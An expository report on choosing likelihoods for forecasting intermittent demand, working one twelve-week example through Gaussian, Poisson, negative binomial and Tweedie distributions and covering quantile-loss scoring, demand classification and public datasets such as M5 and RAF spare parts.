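# Tweedie and negative binomial likelihoods for forecasting demand with many zeros and occasional large counts

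## Demand that is mostly zero and sometimes large

Intermittent demand is zero in some periods, often most of them, and positive in the rest. Spare parts, slow-moving supermarket items, much of a large online shop's catalogue, and premium seats on a thinly used air route all have this kind of demand. To forecast it with its uncertainty, a forecaster has to choose a probability distribution. This report covers the negative binomial, a distribution over whole-number counts, and the Tweedie, which combines a positive probability of exactly zero with a continuous distribution over positive amounts. The more familiar alternatives are the bell-shaped Gaussian and the Poisson, which is the standard starting point for counts.

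### Why a stock decision needs more than the mean

Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, gives a typical short history of requests for seats in a small airline market: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. A busier product might sell the following quantities over twelve weeks (the numbers are invented):

2, 0, 0, 9, 0, 5, 0, 3, 12, 0, 0, 5

Demand is zero in half the weeks. It averages 3 units a week with a variance of 15, and demand in the highest week is four times the mean.

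Suppose the shop forecasts the mean perfectly and refills its shelf to that level, 3 units, at the start of every week. Customers who find the shelf empty buy elsewhere. The shelf still runs short in four of the twelve weeks, and the shop loses sales of 19 of the 36 units that customers wanted. In six other weeks, all 3 units sit unsold.

How much the shop should stock depends on the cost of each unit short, *a*, and the cost of each unit left over, *b*. Another unit is worth stocking as long as *a* times the probability that demand exceeds the current stock is larger than *b* times the probability that it does not. This stops being true once the probability of meeting all demand reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the best stock level is the corresponding quantile of demand. If a missed sale costs 19 times as much as a leftover unit, the shop should stock to the 95% quantile; if it costs 99 times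 as much, to the 99% quantile. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) note in *fable.intermittent* that forecast errors usually have asymmetric costs, so the optimal forecast is a quantile of the predictive distribution, and for inventory control it lies in the upper tail. Airlines face a similar problem when they decide how many premium seats to keep for late bookings. Gudavadze notes that the probability of no request, the probability of at least one, and the upper quantiles can each change that decision.

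Recorded zeros need care before modelling because some are weak evidence about demand. A product that was out of stock sold nothing, however many customers wanted it, and a cancelled flight took no bookings. Gudavadze warns that treating such zeros as ordinary ones biases a count model, whichever distribution it uses.

### The Gaussian and the Poisson on one example

The observation model, or likelihood, is the probability distribution that a forecasting model assumes for each observed value, given the model's parameters at that time. It determines the shape of the uncertainty around those parameters, while the rest of the forecasting model changes them from period to period. For intermittent demand, the features of that shape that matter most are the zero mass, which is the probability of exactly zero, and the length of the upper tail.

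Counts of this kind usually show overdispersion, a variance larger than the mean. A Poisson distribution cannot represent it, because its variance always equals its mean. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, plotted variance against mean for 30,490 series of Walmart sales, and almost every point lay clearly above the line where the two are equal. Boylan and Syntetos's chapter *Forecasting Mean Demand* explains that a Poisson needs only an estimate of the mean, whereas a negative binomial or normal distribution also needs an estimate of the variance.

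A product with mean demand 3 and variance 15 per period, like the twelve-week series above, is strongly overdispersed because its variance is five times its mean. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) plots its candidate distributions side by side with this same mean and variance.

A Gaussian can match the series' mean of 3 and variance of 15. Its standard deviation is then √15, or 3.87, so zero is only 0.77 standard deviations below the mean and about 22% of the probability falls on negative sales. Because the Gaussian is continuous, exactly zero has probability zero, even though it is the most common outcome in the series. The 99% quantile is 3 + 2.33 × 3.87 = 12.0, a level the product reached once in twelve weeks.

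A common fix is to move all the negative probability to zero. This puts 22% of the probability at zero, but that figure is determined by the mean and variance rather than by how often demand is zero. The fix also raises the mean from 3 to about 3.5, so a forecast that was right on average becomes 16% too high. The upper tail doesn't change, so the 99% quantile stays at about 12. A skewed distribution with the original mean and variance can put that quantile well above 12.

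The Poisson has the right support, whole numbers from zero upwards, but it makes both empty weeks and large counts too rare. With a mean of 3, its probability of zero is e⁻³, or 5%, but six of the twelve weeks had no sales. Its 99% quantile is 8, which sales exceeded twice. It predicts 12 or more sales in only about one week in 14,000. Changing the mean, its only parameter, cannot fix both problems, because a Poisson that gives zero a probability of one half has a mean of only 0.69, which makes large counts even rarer.

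| Mean 3, variance 15 | Gaussian | Poisson (mean 3 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below zero | 22% | 0 |
| Probability of exactly zero | 0 | 5% |
| 99% quantile | 12.0 | 8 |

An ordinary count distribution with a low mean or a large variance can produce many zeros, so many zeros alone don't establish zero inflation. Gudavadze's test is to remove the periods without supply and check whether zeros are still clearly more frequent than a well-fitted count model implies. A zero-inflated or hurdle model, which gives zeros a separate mechanism, makes sense only if they are.

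### Measuring sparsity and volatility

Intermittent series vary widely, and the literature describes them with two numbers. The average inter-demand interval (ADI) measures sparsity. Long, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, compute it as the number of days since the first sale divided by the number of days with a sale, so a product that sells every tenth day has an ADI of 10. The squared coefficient of variation of non-zero demand (CV²) measures how much the quantities sold vary. It is the variance of the non-zero values divided by the square of their mean. The twelve-week series has sales in 6 of 12 weeks, which gives an ADI of 2. Its non-zero values have mean 6 and variance 12, which gives a CV² of 12/36, or 0.33.

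Researchers commonly cut these scales at an ADI of 1.32 and a CV² of 0.49. The documentation of *m5_demand_type*, a function in the R language for sorting the Walmart series, sets out the four resulting classes:

| | CV² below 0.49 | CV² of 0.49 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADI below 1.32 | smooth | erratic |
| ADI of 1.32 or more | intermittent | lumpy |

The twelve-week series falls in the "intermittent" cell. The term is narrower here than in its usual sense, which covers any series with zeros, including lumpy ones.

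The cut-offs began as a rule for choosing a forecasting method. Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, compared the theoretical mean squared errors of exponential smoothing, Croston's method (which smooths the sizes of demands and the intervals between them separately) and a modified version of Croston's method. They then tested the resulting rules on 3,000 series from the car industry. According to Heinecke, Syntetos and Wang (2011), in *Forecasting-based SKU classification*, the rules separate cases where Croston's original method forecasts better from those where the modified one does. Long and colleagues instead identify the two methods as simple exponential smoothing and the modified method. In both accounts, an ADI of 1.32 marks a switch between two point forecasts, and its derivation does not concern probability distributions.

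The threshold determines which series enter an experiment. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, kept only series with an ADI above 1.32, which left 1,227 of the 3,000 series in a dataset of automotive parts. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues objected that the threshold was never a definition of intermittency, and kept every series with at least one zero. They report that their results are quite consistent under either rule, which supports comparisons between the two papers, though the averages come from different mixes of products.

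### Scoring a forecast

A forecast quantile needs a score that rewards the right quantile, and the standard one is the quantile loss. For a quantile level *q*, a forecast ŷ and an observed value y, it equals

2*q*(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and 2(1 − *q*)(ŷ − y) if y < ŷ.

Lower is better. The factor 2 makes the loss at *q* = 0.5 equal to the absolute error; some papers leave it out. At *q* = 0.99 each unit of under-forecasting adds 99 times as much loss as a unit of over-forecasting, the same asymmetry as in the stock problem above. With the Poisson's quantile of 8, a week with 12 sales gives a loss of 7.92 and an empty week gives 0.16. Over the twelve weeks the average loss is 0.93 for the Poisson's 8 and 0.18 for the Gaussian's 12. Twelve weeks are far too few to judge a 99% quantile, but they do show that a few weeks can dominate the score, since almost nine tenths of the Poisson's loss comes from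 two of them. On real data too, a few large surprises largely determine the average loss at high quantile levels. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani therefore report means across series rather than medians, which would overlook those cases.

The raw loss is in units of the product, so products that sell in the hundreds would dominate an average across products. The scaled quantile loss divides it by the average loss of the series' own empirical quantile on the training data (for the 99% level, this quantile is the value that 99% of past observations did not exceed). A score of 1 is a harder target than matching the historical quantile on new data, because the denominator measures that quantile on the same data used to compute it, which understates its loss on new data. In Damato, Azzimonti and Corani's experiments on the Walmart data, the historical quantile scored 1.88 at the median and 1.25 at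 the 99% level on new data, so a model must score below those figures to beat it.

Damato, Zambon and colleagues scale the scores differently, dropping the factor 2 and dividing by the average absolute change from one period to the next in the training data. Their scores at the highest levels are often below 0.1, where the other definition gives values above 1, so the two sets of scores can't be compared. The first scheme uses levels 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and the second uses 0.5, 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. Both leave out low quantiles, which are zero for most series under almost any model.

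For forecasts of the mean, the usual score is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

RMSSE = √[ mean of (y_t − ŷ_t)² over the test periods ÷ mean of (y_t − y_{t−1})² over the training periods ]

The denominator is the error of the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) uses squared errors because the median minimises absolute error, and the median of a sparse series is at or near zero. In Gudavadze's airline series, forecasting zero in every period gives a mean absolute error of 0.33, while forecasting the true mean of one third gives 0.52, so the useless forecast scores better. Under squared error, the mean forecast scores better, with an error of 0.44 against 0.56 for the zero forecast.

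RMSSE and the quantile loss can rank two models differently, because a model may forecast the mean well and still estimate the 99% quantile poorly.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on the two distributions comes from a few public datasets. The series lengths below include the final periods that experimenters hold back for testing. ADI and CV² are averages across series reported by Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, except for Pasta, where they are medians reported by Damato, Zambon and colleagues.

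| Dataset | Contents | Series | Frequency and length | ADI | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | Walmart sales by product and store | 30,490 | daily, 1,969 days | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| RAF | Royal Air Force spare parts | 5,000 | monthly, 84 months | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Auto | automotive spare parts | 3,000 | monthly, 24 months | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Carparts | car parts | 2,493 | monthly, 51 months | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Online retail | items from one online shop | 1,191 | daily, 90 days | 10.1 | 1.2 |
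| Pasta | pasta products of four brands | 118 | daily, 1,798 days | 1.25 | 0.61 |

M5 takes its name from a 2020 forecasting competition that drew 5,507 teams. It covers 3,049 products in ten stores and includes prices, a calendar of events and the days on which stores accepted food-assistance benefits. Some experiments use TinyM5, a subset of 280 series. About half of TinyM5's observations are zero and its median ADI is 2.06, so it is probably an easier test than the full set.

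The online-retail data also come in two versions. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani used 2,023 series of 364 days each, while Damato, Rubattu and colleagues used 1,191 series of 90 days. A result on one version may not hold on the other, especially at the 99% level, where 90 days contain hardly any relevant observations.

Zeros make up 90% of observations in RAF but only 22% in Auto. For a typical RAF part, every quantile up to about the 90% level is therefore zero, and only higher quantiles can separate a good model from a poor one. Auto has fewer zeros, but each series has only two years of monthly data for estimating the size of rare large orders. Pasta has a similar share of zeros, 24%, and nearly five years of daily sales. Its quantities vary more, and promotions account for some of the spikes, so it tests forecasts of the upper tail more than forecasts of zeros.

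## The negative binomial: a Poisson whose rate varies

A Poisson with mean 3 has the same average rate every week, so it makes both empty weeks and big weeks too rare. In the negative binomial, demand within each week is still Poisson, but the rate changes from week to week, so weeks with a low rate produce most of the zeros and weeks with a high rate produce the large counts.

### A gamma-distributed rate

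The standard distribution for the rate is the gamma, a right-skewed distribution over positive numbers. It has two parameters, a shape and a scale. Its mean is the shape times the scale, and its variance is the shape times the square of the scale. For the negative binomial, the shape is *r* and the scale is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *r* is any positive number and *p* lies between 0 and 1.

Write λ for one week's rate and g(λ) for the gamma density. A forecaster who knew λ would use the Poisson probability of y sales. Nobody observes λ, so the forecast averages that probability over all possible rates:

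P(Y = y) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] g(λ) dλ

The Poisson probability and the gamma density each contain a power of λ times an exponential in λ. Their product therefore has the same form as a gamma density, and the integral has an exact solution:

P(Y = y) = [Γ(y + r) / (Γ(r) y!)] p^r (1 − p)^y, for y = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The gamma distribution's main advantage is that it gives this exact solution. A lognormal rate would be as plausible for a shop, but it gives no formula this simple. Johnson, Kemp and Kotz (2005), in *Univariate Discrete Distributions*, credit the derivation to Greenwood and Yule, who used it in 1920 to describe accidents among people whose accident rates differed.

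Mean demand equals the mean rate, μ = *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The variance has two parts. The Poisson within each week contributes μ on average, and the changes in the rate contribute the variance of the gamma, which is μ²/*r*. Together they come to

μ + μ²/r = μ/p.

Because *p* is below 1, the variance is always larger than the mean. Setting *y* to 0 in the probability function gives *p^r*, the probability of a zero count.

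The twelve-week series has mean 3 and variance 15, so *p* = 3/15 = 0.2 and *r* = 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The rate then has mean 3 and variance 12, so four fifths of the variance in sales comes from changes in the rate. The rate is below 1 in about 35% of weeks and above 10 in about 5%. The probability of zero sales is 0.2^0.75, or 0.299, six times the Poisson's 5%. The 99% quantile is 18, against 8 for the Poisson and 12 for the Gaussian. Sales of 12 or more have a probability of 4.2%, or about one week in 24, compared with one week in 14,000 under the Poisson.

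The series had no sales in half its weeks, well above the 30% expected under the fitted distribution. Twelve weeks are too few to count this against the distribution, because a product with a true zero mass of 0.299 would have six or more empty weeks in twelve about 12% of the time. If the share stayed at one half for several years, however, the fit would be wrong, and two parameters leave little room to correct it. Setting the mean to 3 and the zero mass to one half fixes the variance of a negative binomial at about 35.

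The parameter names come from an older use of the distribution. If *r* is a whole number, the negative binomial describes the number of failures before the *r*-th success in independent trials, each with success probability *p*. That is why *p* is called the "success probability", even though a high *p* means low demand for a given *r*. This interpretation doesn't apply to a product with *r* = 0.75, because the number of successes must be whole, but the formula still works.

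### A Poisson number of orders

The same distribution also follows from a constant rate of orders whose sizes vary. Suppose that the number of orders in a week is Poisson with mean −*r* ln *p*. Each order has an independent size S, which follows the logarithmic distribution:

P(S = s) = −(1 − p)^s / (s ln p), for s = 1, 2, 3, …

The total is then negative binomial with parameters *r* and *p*. The proof uses generating functions. The generating function of a count Y is the expected value of z^Y, and it determines the whole distribution. For one order, it is

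G(z) = ln(1 − (1 − p)z) / ln p.

For the sum of a Poisson number of orders with mean κ, it is exp(κ(G(z) − 1)). Putting in κ = −*r* ln *p* cancels the logarithms of *p* in the denominator and leaves

[p / (1 − (1 − p)z)]^r,

which is the generating function of the negative binomial. Johnson and colleagues trace this derivation to Lüders in 1934 and Quenouille in 1949.

In the running example, the shop receives an average of 1.21 orders a week with an average size of 2.49 units, which gives the mean of 3 units a week. A week has no sales exactly when it has no orders, which happens with probability e^(−1.207) = 0.299, the same zero mass as before. Half of all orders are for one unit, a fifth are for two, and one in 39 is for ten or more. A spike can therefore come from one large order or from several orders in the same week.

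Military stock controllers adopted the distribution early. Wright (1961), in *Additional Notes On The Negative Binomial Distribution*, written at the US Navy's parts centre in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, asked why it described so many demand problems there. Wright suggested that the underlying use of parts was usually Poisson and that ordering habits distorted it. Large orders greatly increase the variance of demand without changing its long-run mean. Wright also relayed an observation that people apparently preferred to order even numbers of units. If so, the logarithmic distribution of order sizes is wrong in detail, because its probabilities fall steadily from one unit upwards. It would fit badly for a product that customers buy in sixes.

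Sherbrooke (1966), in *METRIC*, used the order-based version to choose stock levels for expensive repairable parts in a system of Air Force bases and the central depot that supplied them. Sherbrooke's earlier work had given order sizes a geometric distribution, but *METRIC* switched to the logarithmic because the resulting negative binomial probabilities were easy to compute. The two distributions gave almost identical results when the variance of demand was less than three times the mean, as it was for the parts of interest. In the running example, the variance is five times the mean, which is outside that range.

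Deemer, Kaplan and Kruse (1974), in *Application of Negative Binomial Probability to Inventory Control*, worked out how to use negative binomial demand over the delivery time in the reorder-point model that the Department of Defense was using for wholesale supplies. They cited empirical evidence that the distribution suited many items. Summing its probabilities took too much computing time when stock levels were high, so they replaced the sums with a normal approximation.

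Varying rates and varying order sizes can give exactly the same distribution of weekly totals, so weekly totals alone can't be used to tell them apart. Totals over longer periods sometimes can. If orders of varying size arrive independently, or if the rate changes independently every week, a four-week total is negative binomial with the same *p* and four times the *r*. In the example, its mean is 12, its variance is 60, and the chance of selling nothing for four weeks is 0.8%. If each new rate instead lasts for four weeks, the mean is still 12, but the variance is 204 and the chance of selling nothing is 12%. A shop that multiplied its weekly variance by four would then badly underestimate the risk over a four-week delivery time.

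Adams, Abell and Isaacson (1993), in *Modeling and Forecasting the Demand for Aircraft Recoverable Spare Parts*, studied this question for the Air Force. They concluded that batches typically did not cause the large variability of demand for these parts, and that changes in the underlying rate played an important role. They also showed that when the rate drifts, the estimated ratio of variance to mean rises as the analyst groups the data into longer periods, as it does in the four-week example. The finding about batches may not apply to shops, where many customers buy several units at once.

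### What stays fixed when demand changes

A forecasting model predicts a mean that changes over time. Since the negative binomial has two parameters, the model also needs a rule for how the variance changes with the mean, and two conventions are common.

Some models hold *p* fixed and let *r* increase with the mean, which gives a variance of μ/*p*, proportional to the mean. Others hold *r* fixed and let *p* change, which gives a variance of μ + μ²/*r*. This grows with the square of the mean once the mean is large compared with *r*. Both conventions were in print by the early 1950s, and regression textbooks often label them NB1 (fixed *p*) and NB2 (fixed *r*).

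The choice makes little difference while demand is steady, but it matters a great deal when demand doubles:

| | Mean 3 | Mean 6, *p* fixed | Mean 6, *r* fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| *p* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| Variance | 15 | 30 | 54 |
| Zero mass | 30% | 9% | 19% |
| Orders per week | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.65 |
| Mean order size | 2.49 | 2.49 | 3.64 |
| 99% quantile | 18 | 25 | 34 |

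With *p* fixed, the shop has gained more customers of the same kind. Orders come twice as often but their sizes do not change, so empty weeks become much rarer. With *r* fixed, the rate doubles in every week, slow or fast. Very slow weeks are still slow, so the probability of an empty week stays at 19%, while fast weeks become faster. A shop that stocks to the 99% quantile needs 25 units with *p* fixed and 34 with *r* fixed, although the mean forecast is the same.

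The gap widens as demand grows. At ten times the original demand, the standard deviation is 41% of the mean if *p* is fixed and 117% if *r* is fixed. Fixing *p* therefore implies that forecast errors for popular products are small relative to mean demand, while fixing *r* implies that they stay large however much the products sell.

Published models differ in which parameter they hold fixed as the mean changes. Sherbrooke kept each part's variance-to-mean ratio constant, which fixes *p*. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, did the same in a model for car parts that updates the mean by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent observations more weight. So did de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) in their M5 competition entry, *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*.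 Damato and colleagues tested several local models, which are fitted to one series at a time. One of these, GAS-NB, changes the mean over time but estimates *r* only once for each series. The neural networks in the same experiments output new values of both *r* and *p* for every period, so they can learn either pattern or something in between.

These works also use different symbols, and a reader who takes a *q* or a *b* from one into another will get the wrong variance:

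| Model | Symbols in terms of *r* and *p* | Fixed as the mean moves |
|---|---|---|
| Sherbrooke | k = r, q = 1/p | *p* |
| Snyder and colleagues | a = r, b = p/(1 − p) | *p* |
| de Rezende and colleagues | λ = mean, θ = (1 − p)/p | *p* |
| GAS-NB | mean and r | *r* |
| Neural networks of Damato and colleagues | r and p | neither |

A 1989 method by Harvey and Fernandes ties *p* to how quickly the forecast reacts to new sales. Its gamma distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the current rate. Snyder and colleagues show that, after enough periods, 1 − *p* equals the smoothing weight on the newest observation. A product with *p* = 0.2 would need a weight of 0.8, so each forecast would mostly repeat last week's sales. The model that Snyder and colleagues propose estimates the weight and *p* separately.

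Adams and colleagues associate high variance-to-mean ratios with high demand rates. This is some evidence for fixing *r* rather than *p*, because the ratio rises with the mean only when *r* is fixed. But they compared different aircraft parts, and the busier parts may differ from the quiet ones in other ways. Their result therefore does not establish how the ratio changes when demand for a single product doubles. That probably depends on why demand doubles, since adding a second group of customers resembles the fixed-*p* case and a season that scales all demand up resembles the fixed-*r* case.

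### One peak and a geometric tail

The shape of the distribution follows from the ratio of neighbouring probabilities:

P(Y = y + 1) / P(Y = y) = (1 − p)(y + r)/(y + 1)

If *r* is 1 or less, this ratio is below 1 for every y, so the probabilities fall as y grows and zero is the most likely outcome. If *r* is above 1, the ratio can start above 1, but it shrinks as y grows and stays below 1 once it gets there. The probabilities therefore have a single peak, though two neighbouring values can tie for it. In the table above, doubling demand with *r* fixed leaves the peak at zero, while doubling it with *p* fixed moves the peak to a tie between 1 and 2.

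The negative binomial has only one peak, which limits how well it can fit intermittent demand. A product might sell nothing in half of all weeks and about six units in most of the others. Its sales distribution then has peaks at zero and near six, and no choice of *r* and *p* can reproduce both. A fitted negative binomial would spread probability over sales of one, two and three units, which hardly ever occur.

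For large y, the ratio approaches 1 − *p*, so the tail is approximately geometric. In the example, each large count is about 80% as likely as the one before, so the probability halves roughly every three units. The corresponding Poisson ratio, 3/(y + 1), keeps shrinking. Going from 12 units to 13 multiplies the Poisson probability by 0.23 and the negative binomial probability by 0.78.

This tail is longer than the Poisson's, but the fitted distribution still gives a week with 60 or more sales a probability of only about 1 in 1.5 million. If a caterer occasionally buys 60 units, the model can fit those orders only by raising the variance for every week, which also changes the probability of zero sales and the middle of the distribution.

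The negative binomial approaches the Poisson as *r* grows without bound and *p* approaches 1, with the mean held fixed. The variance of the rate, μ²/*r*, shrinks to zero, so every week has the same rate. In the order-based derivation, almost every order becomes a single unit. Wright compared the two distributions at a mean of 0.5, with the negative binomial's variance only 1% larger than the mean. The probability of zero was 0.607 for the Poisson and 0.608 for the negative binomial, and the probability of four units was 0.0016 and 0.0017 respectively. Snyder and colleagues replaced the negative binomial with the Poisson whenever the estimated variance came within about 1% of the mean. The negative binomial cannot represent demand whose variance is smaller than its mean.

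Letting *r* shrink towards zero with *p* fixed gives the opposite extreme. Nearly all the probability moves to a count of zero, and the nonzero counts follow the logarithmic distribution. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) derives this limit for an unrelated purpose. The limit makes sense for a product that sells once or twice a year, because two orders almost never fall in the same week, so nearly every nonzero weekly total is the size of a single order.

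### Whole numbers only

A negative binomial variable can only take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, so sales of 2.5 kilograms of cheese or revenue of £7.40 have probability zero under any *r* and *p*. Software may still return a number for such values, because the gamma function accepts fractions, but that number is not a probability, and a likelihood built from it has no clear meaning.

The restriction also affects products that sell in whole units. Forecasters often divide each series by its average to put fast- and slow-selling products on one scale for a neural network, and the divided values are no longer counts. Damato and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the network's inputs and adjusting the distribution's parameters, but computing the likelihood on the original counts. Changing the unit can also cause trouble. If a wholesaler sells only cases of twelve bottles, the number of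 cases may be negative binomial, but the number of bottles is not, because it is always a multiple of twelve and the distribution gives positive probability to every whole number.

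## The Tweedie: a random number of gamma-sized orders

Unlike the negative binomial, whose order sizes are whole numbers, the Tweedie distribution can describe cheese sold by weight. Both have a Poisson number of orders, but each Tweedie order's size comes from a continuous gamma distribution. A week without orders totals exactly zero, and any other week can have any positive total, such as 2.5 kilograms or £7.40.

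Withers and Nadarajah, in *On the Compound Poisson-Gamma Distribution*, credit the construction to Fisher and Cornish, who proposed it for rainfall. In their model, the number of rainfalls in a period is Poisson, each rainfall brings a gamma-distributed amount, and the total for a dry period is exactly zero. Insurance claims follow the same pattern. According to *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2026), insurers adopted the Tweedie partly because it replaces two separate models, one for how often claims arrive and one for how much they cost.

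### A variance that follows a power of the mean

The usual definition starts from the variance rather than from orders:

Var(Y) = φμ^ρ

Here μ is the mean, φ is a positive number called the dispersion, and ρ is the power. With φ and ρ fixed, doubling the mean multiplies the variance by 2^ρ.

The rule comes from Bent Jørgensen's work on exponential dispersion models. Cordeiro, Labouriau and Botter (2019), in *An introduction to Bent Jørgensen's ideas*, explain these models by starting from the Gaussian, whose density depends on the squared distance between the observation and the mean. Jørgensen replaced the squared distance with other measures of how far an observation lies from the centre, which gave a large class of distributions that includes the Poisson and the gamma. In an exponential dispersion model, the variance is the dispersion times a function of the mean, and that function identifies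 the family.

Jørgensen named the families in which the function is a power after Maurice Tweedie, a statistician and medical physicist at the University of Liverpool. Dunn and Smyth (2005), in *Series evaluation of Tweedie exponential dispersion model densities*, credit his 1984 paper with the first systematic study of the underlying distributions. A power of 0 gives the Gaussian, 1 the Poisson, 2 the gamma and 3 the inverse Gaussian, a right-skewed distribution over positive values. Only powers strictly between 1 and 2 combine a positive probability of exactly zero with a continuous distribution over positive amounts, so ρ is between 1 and 2 from here on.

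### From orders to a weekly total

To simulate one week of Tweedie demand, we draw the number of orders from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. We then draw a size for each order from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β (one divided by the scale), and add the sizes. If there are no orders, the total is zero.

Damato and colleagues give the conversion from μ, φ and ρ:

λ = μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ))

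α = (2 − ρ)/(ρ − 1)

β = 1 / (φ(ρ − 1)μ^(ρ−1))

The mean total is the mean number of orders times the mean order size, λα/β, and substituting the three formulas gives μ. Because the number of orders is Poisson, the variance of the total is λ times the average squared order size. For gamma sizes this is λα(1 + α)/β², and the same substitution gives φμ^ρ.

As with the negative binomial, the zero mass is the probability of no orders, e^(−λ). For a positive amount y, the density averages over the possible numbers of orders:

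f(y) = Σ e^(−λ) (λⁿ/n!) Ga(y; nα, β), summing over n = 1, 2, 3, …

Ga(y; nα, β) is the gamma density with shape nα and rate β. It appears because the sum of n independent gamma variables, each with shape α and rate β, has this density. Withers and Nadarajah note that lognormal or Weibull sizes would not give an explicit density in this way. The infinite sum still takes some care to compute.

Sources use α for different quantities. Dunn and Smyth use it for the negative of the gamma shape and write *p* for the power, while Withers and Nadarajah use it for the gamma rate and write ρ for the shape.

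For the twelve-week series, with mean 3 and variance 15, take ρ = 1.5. Insurance modellers often fix the power at this value, which also keeps the arithmetic simple. The dispersion is φ = 15/3^1.5 = 2.89, which gives λ = 1.2, α = 1 and β = 0.4. A gamma distribution with shape 1 is an exponential distribution, so the shop receives an average of 1.2 orders a week, with exponentially distributed sizes averaging 2.5 units. The zero mass is e^(−1.2) = 0.301. About 36% of weeks have one order, 22% have two and 12% have three or more. The negative binomial with the same mean and variance gave almost the same results, with 1.21 orders a week averaging 2.49 units and a zero mass of 0.299.

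The power ρ also determines how the variance divides between the number of orders and their sizes. Variation in the weekly number of orders contributes λα²/β² and variation in order size contributes λα/β², so the number of orders accounts for a share α/(1 + α) = 2 − ρ of the total. The two sources contribute equally at ρ = 1.5, and at ρ = 1.2 the number of orders accounts for four fifths of the variance.

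As ρ approaches 1, order sizes stop varying and all approach φ. The total approaches an ordinary Poisson count only if φ is 1, although *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a text on insurance statistics, gives the Poisson as the limit. With mean 3 and variance 15, φ approaches 5, and the limit is a Poisson number of orders for exactly five units each. As ρ approaches 2, orders become very frequent and mostly tiny, the probability of zero demand approaches 0, and the total approaches a gamma distribution.

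### What happens when demand doubles

If a forecasting model changes the mean μ and holds φ and ρ fixed, the expected number of orders grows in proportion to μ^(2−ρ) and the average order size in proportion to μ^(ρ−1). When mean demand in the example doubles to 6, both rise by a factor of √2, to 1.70 orders averaging 3.54 units. The variance rises to 42.4 and the probability of zero demand falls to 18%.

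The negative binomial's variance rose to 30 with *p* fixed and to 54 with *r* fixed, so the Tweedie's variance at ρ = 1.5 lies between the two. A power near 1 makes the variance almost proportional to the mean, as fixing *p* does, and a power near 2 makes it almost proportional to the mean squared, as fixing *r* does for busy products. A forecaster using the Tweedie can therefore estimate from the data how the variance grows with the mean, but one using the negative binomial has to decide this by choosing which parameter to fix.

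The drawback is that, once φ and ρ are fixed, the mean determines the probability of zero demand. For any power above 1, such a model cannot represent a shop that simply gains more customers of the same kind, whereas a negative binomial with fixed *p* can.

Dunn and Smyth tested the link between the mean and the zeros on the density of fine roots in 511 soil samples from around eight apple trees. Of these samples, 193 (38%) contained no roots. They gave each combination of tree and soil zone its own mean but estimated a single φ and a single ρ, which came to 1.41. The predicted shares of empty samples followed the observed shares well, although the groups with the fewest predicted zeros had somewhat fewer than predicted. They concluded that these data did not need a separate model for zeros. Demand data may behave differently, but the example shows that one mean per group can sometimes account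 for both the zeros and the positive amounts.

### When the positive amounts have their own peak

Damato and colleagues describe the Tweedie as "generally bimodal", with one peak at zero and another among the positive amounts. The peak at zero always exists, since zero is the only value with positive probability. Whether there is a second peak depends on ρ and sometimes also on λ.

A very small positive total almost always comes from a single small order, so the density near zero is close to that of one order, which is proportional to y^(α−1).

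If ρ is below 1.5, then α is above 1 and the density starts from zero at y = 0. It is positive for larger amounts and falls back towards zero in the tail, so it must peak in between.

If ρ is above 1.5, then α is below 1 and the density rises without limit as y approaches zero, so the smallest positive amounts are the most likely. A second peak can still appear at a larger amount if orders are frequent enough, for example at ρ = 1.6 with ten orders a week, but a product with that many orders almost never has a week of zero demand.

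At exactly 1.5, order sizes are exponential. The terms of the density then combine into

f(y) = λβ e^(−λ−βy) S(λβy), where S(u) = 1 + u/2 + u²/12 + … = Σ u^k / (k!(k + 1)!), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Withers and Nadarajah give the same density in terms of a Bessel function. The slope of log f(y) is −β + λβ S′(u)/S(u), with u = λβy. The coefficient of uᵏ in S′ is the coefficient of uᵏ in S divided by k + 2, so S′/S equals 1/2 at u = 0 and is smaller everywhere else. The slope is therefore β(λ/2 − 1) at y = 0 and lower everywhere else. The density falls from the start and has no separate peak if λ is 2 or less, but rises at first and then falls if λ is above 2.

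The running example has λ = 1.2, so it has no second peak. Its density is 0.145 just above zero and falls from there. With φ and ρ unchanged, a peak would appear only once mean demand exceeded 8.3 units a week. Other powers with the same mean and variance give quite different shapes:

| Mean 3, variance 15 | ρ = 1.2 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 4.01 | 2.89 | 2.08 |
| Orders per week, λ | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3 |
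| Gamma shape, α | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean order size | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Density just above zero | 0 | 0.145 | unbounded |
| Separate peak | just above 3 units | none | none |

A second peak matters for products such as the one that sells nothing in half of all weeks and about six units in most of the others. No negative binomial can fit this pattern. A Tweedie with ρ = 1.1, λ = 0.69 and a mean order size of 6 has a zero mass of one half and a peak between five and six units. The fit is still imperfect because the number of orders is Poisson, so about 12% of weeks would have two orders and sell around twelve units, even if the real product never sells that many.

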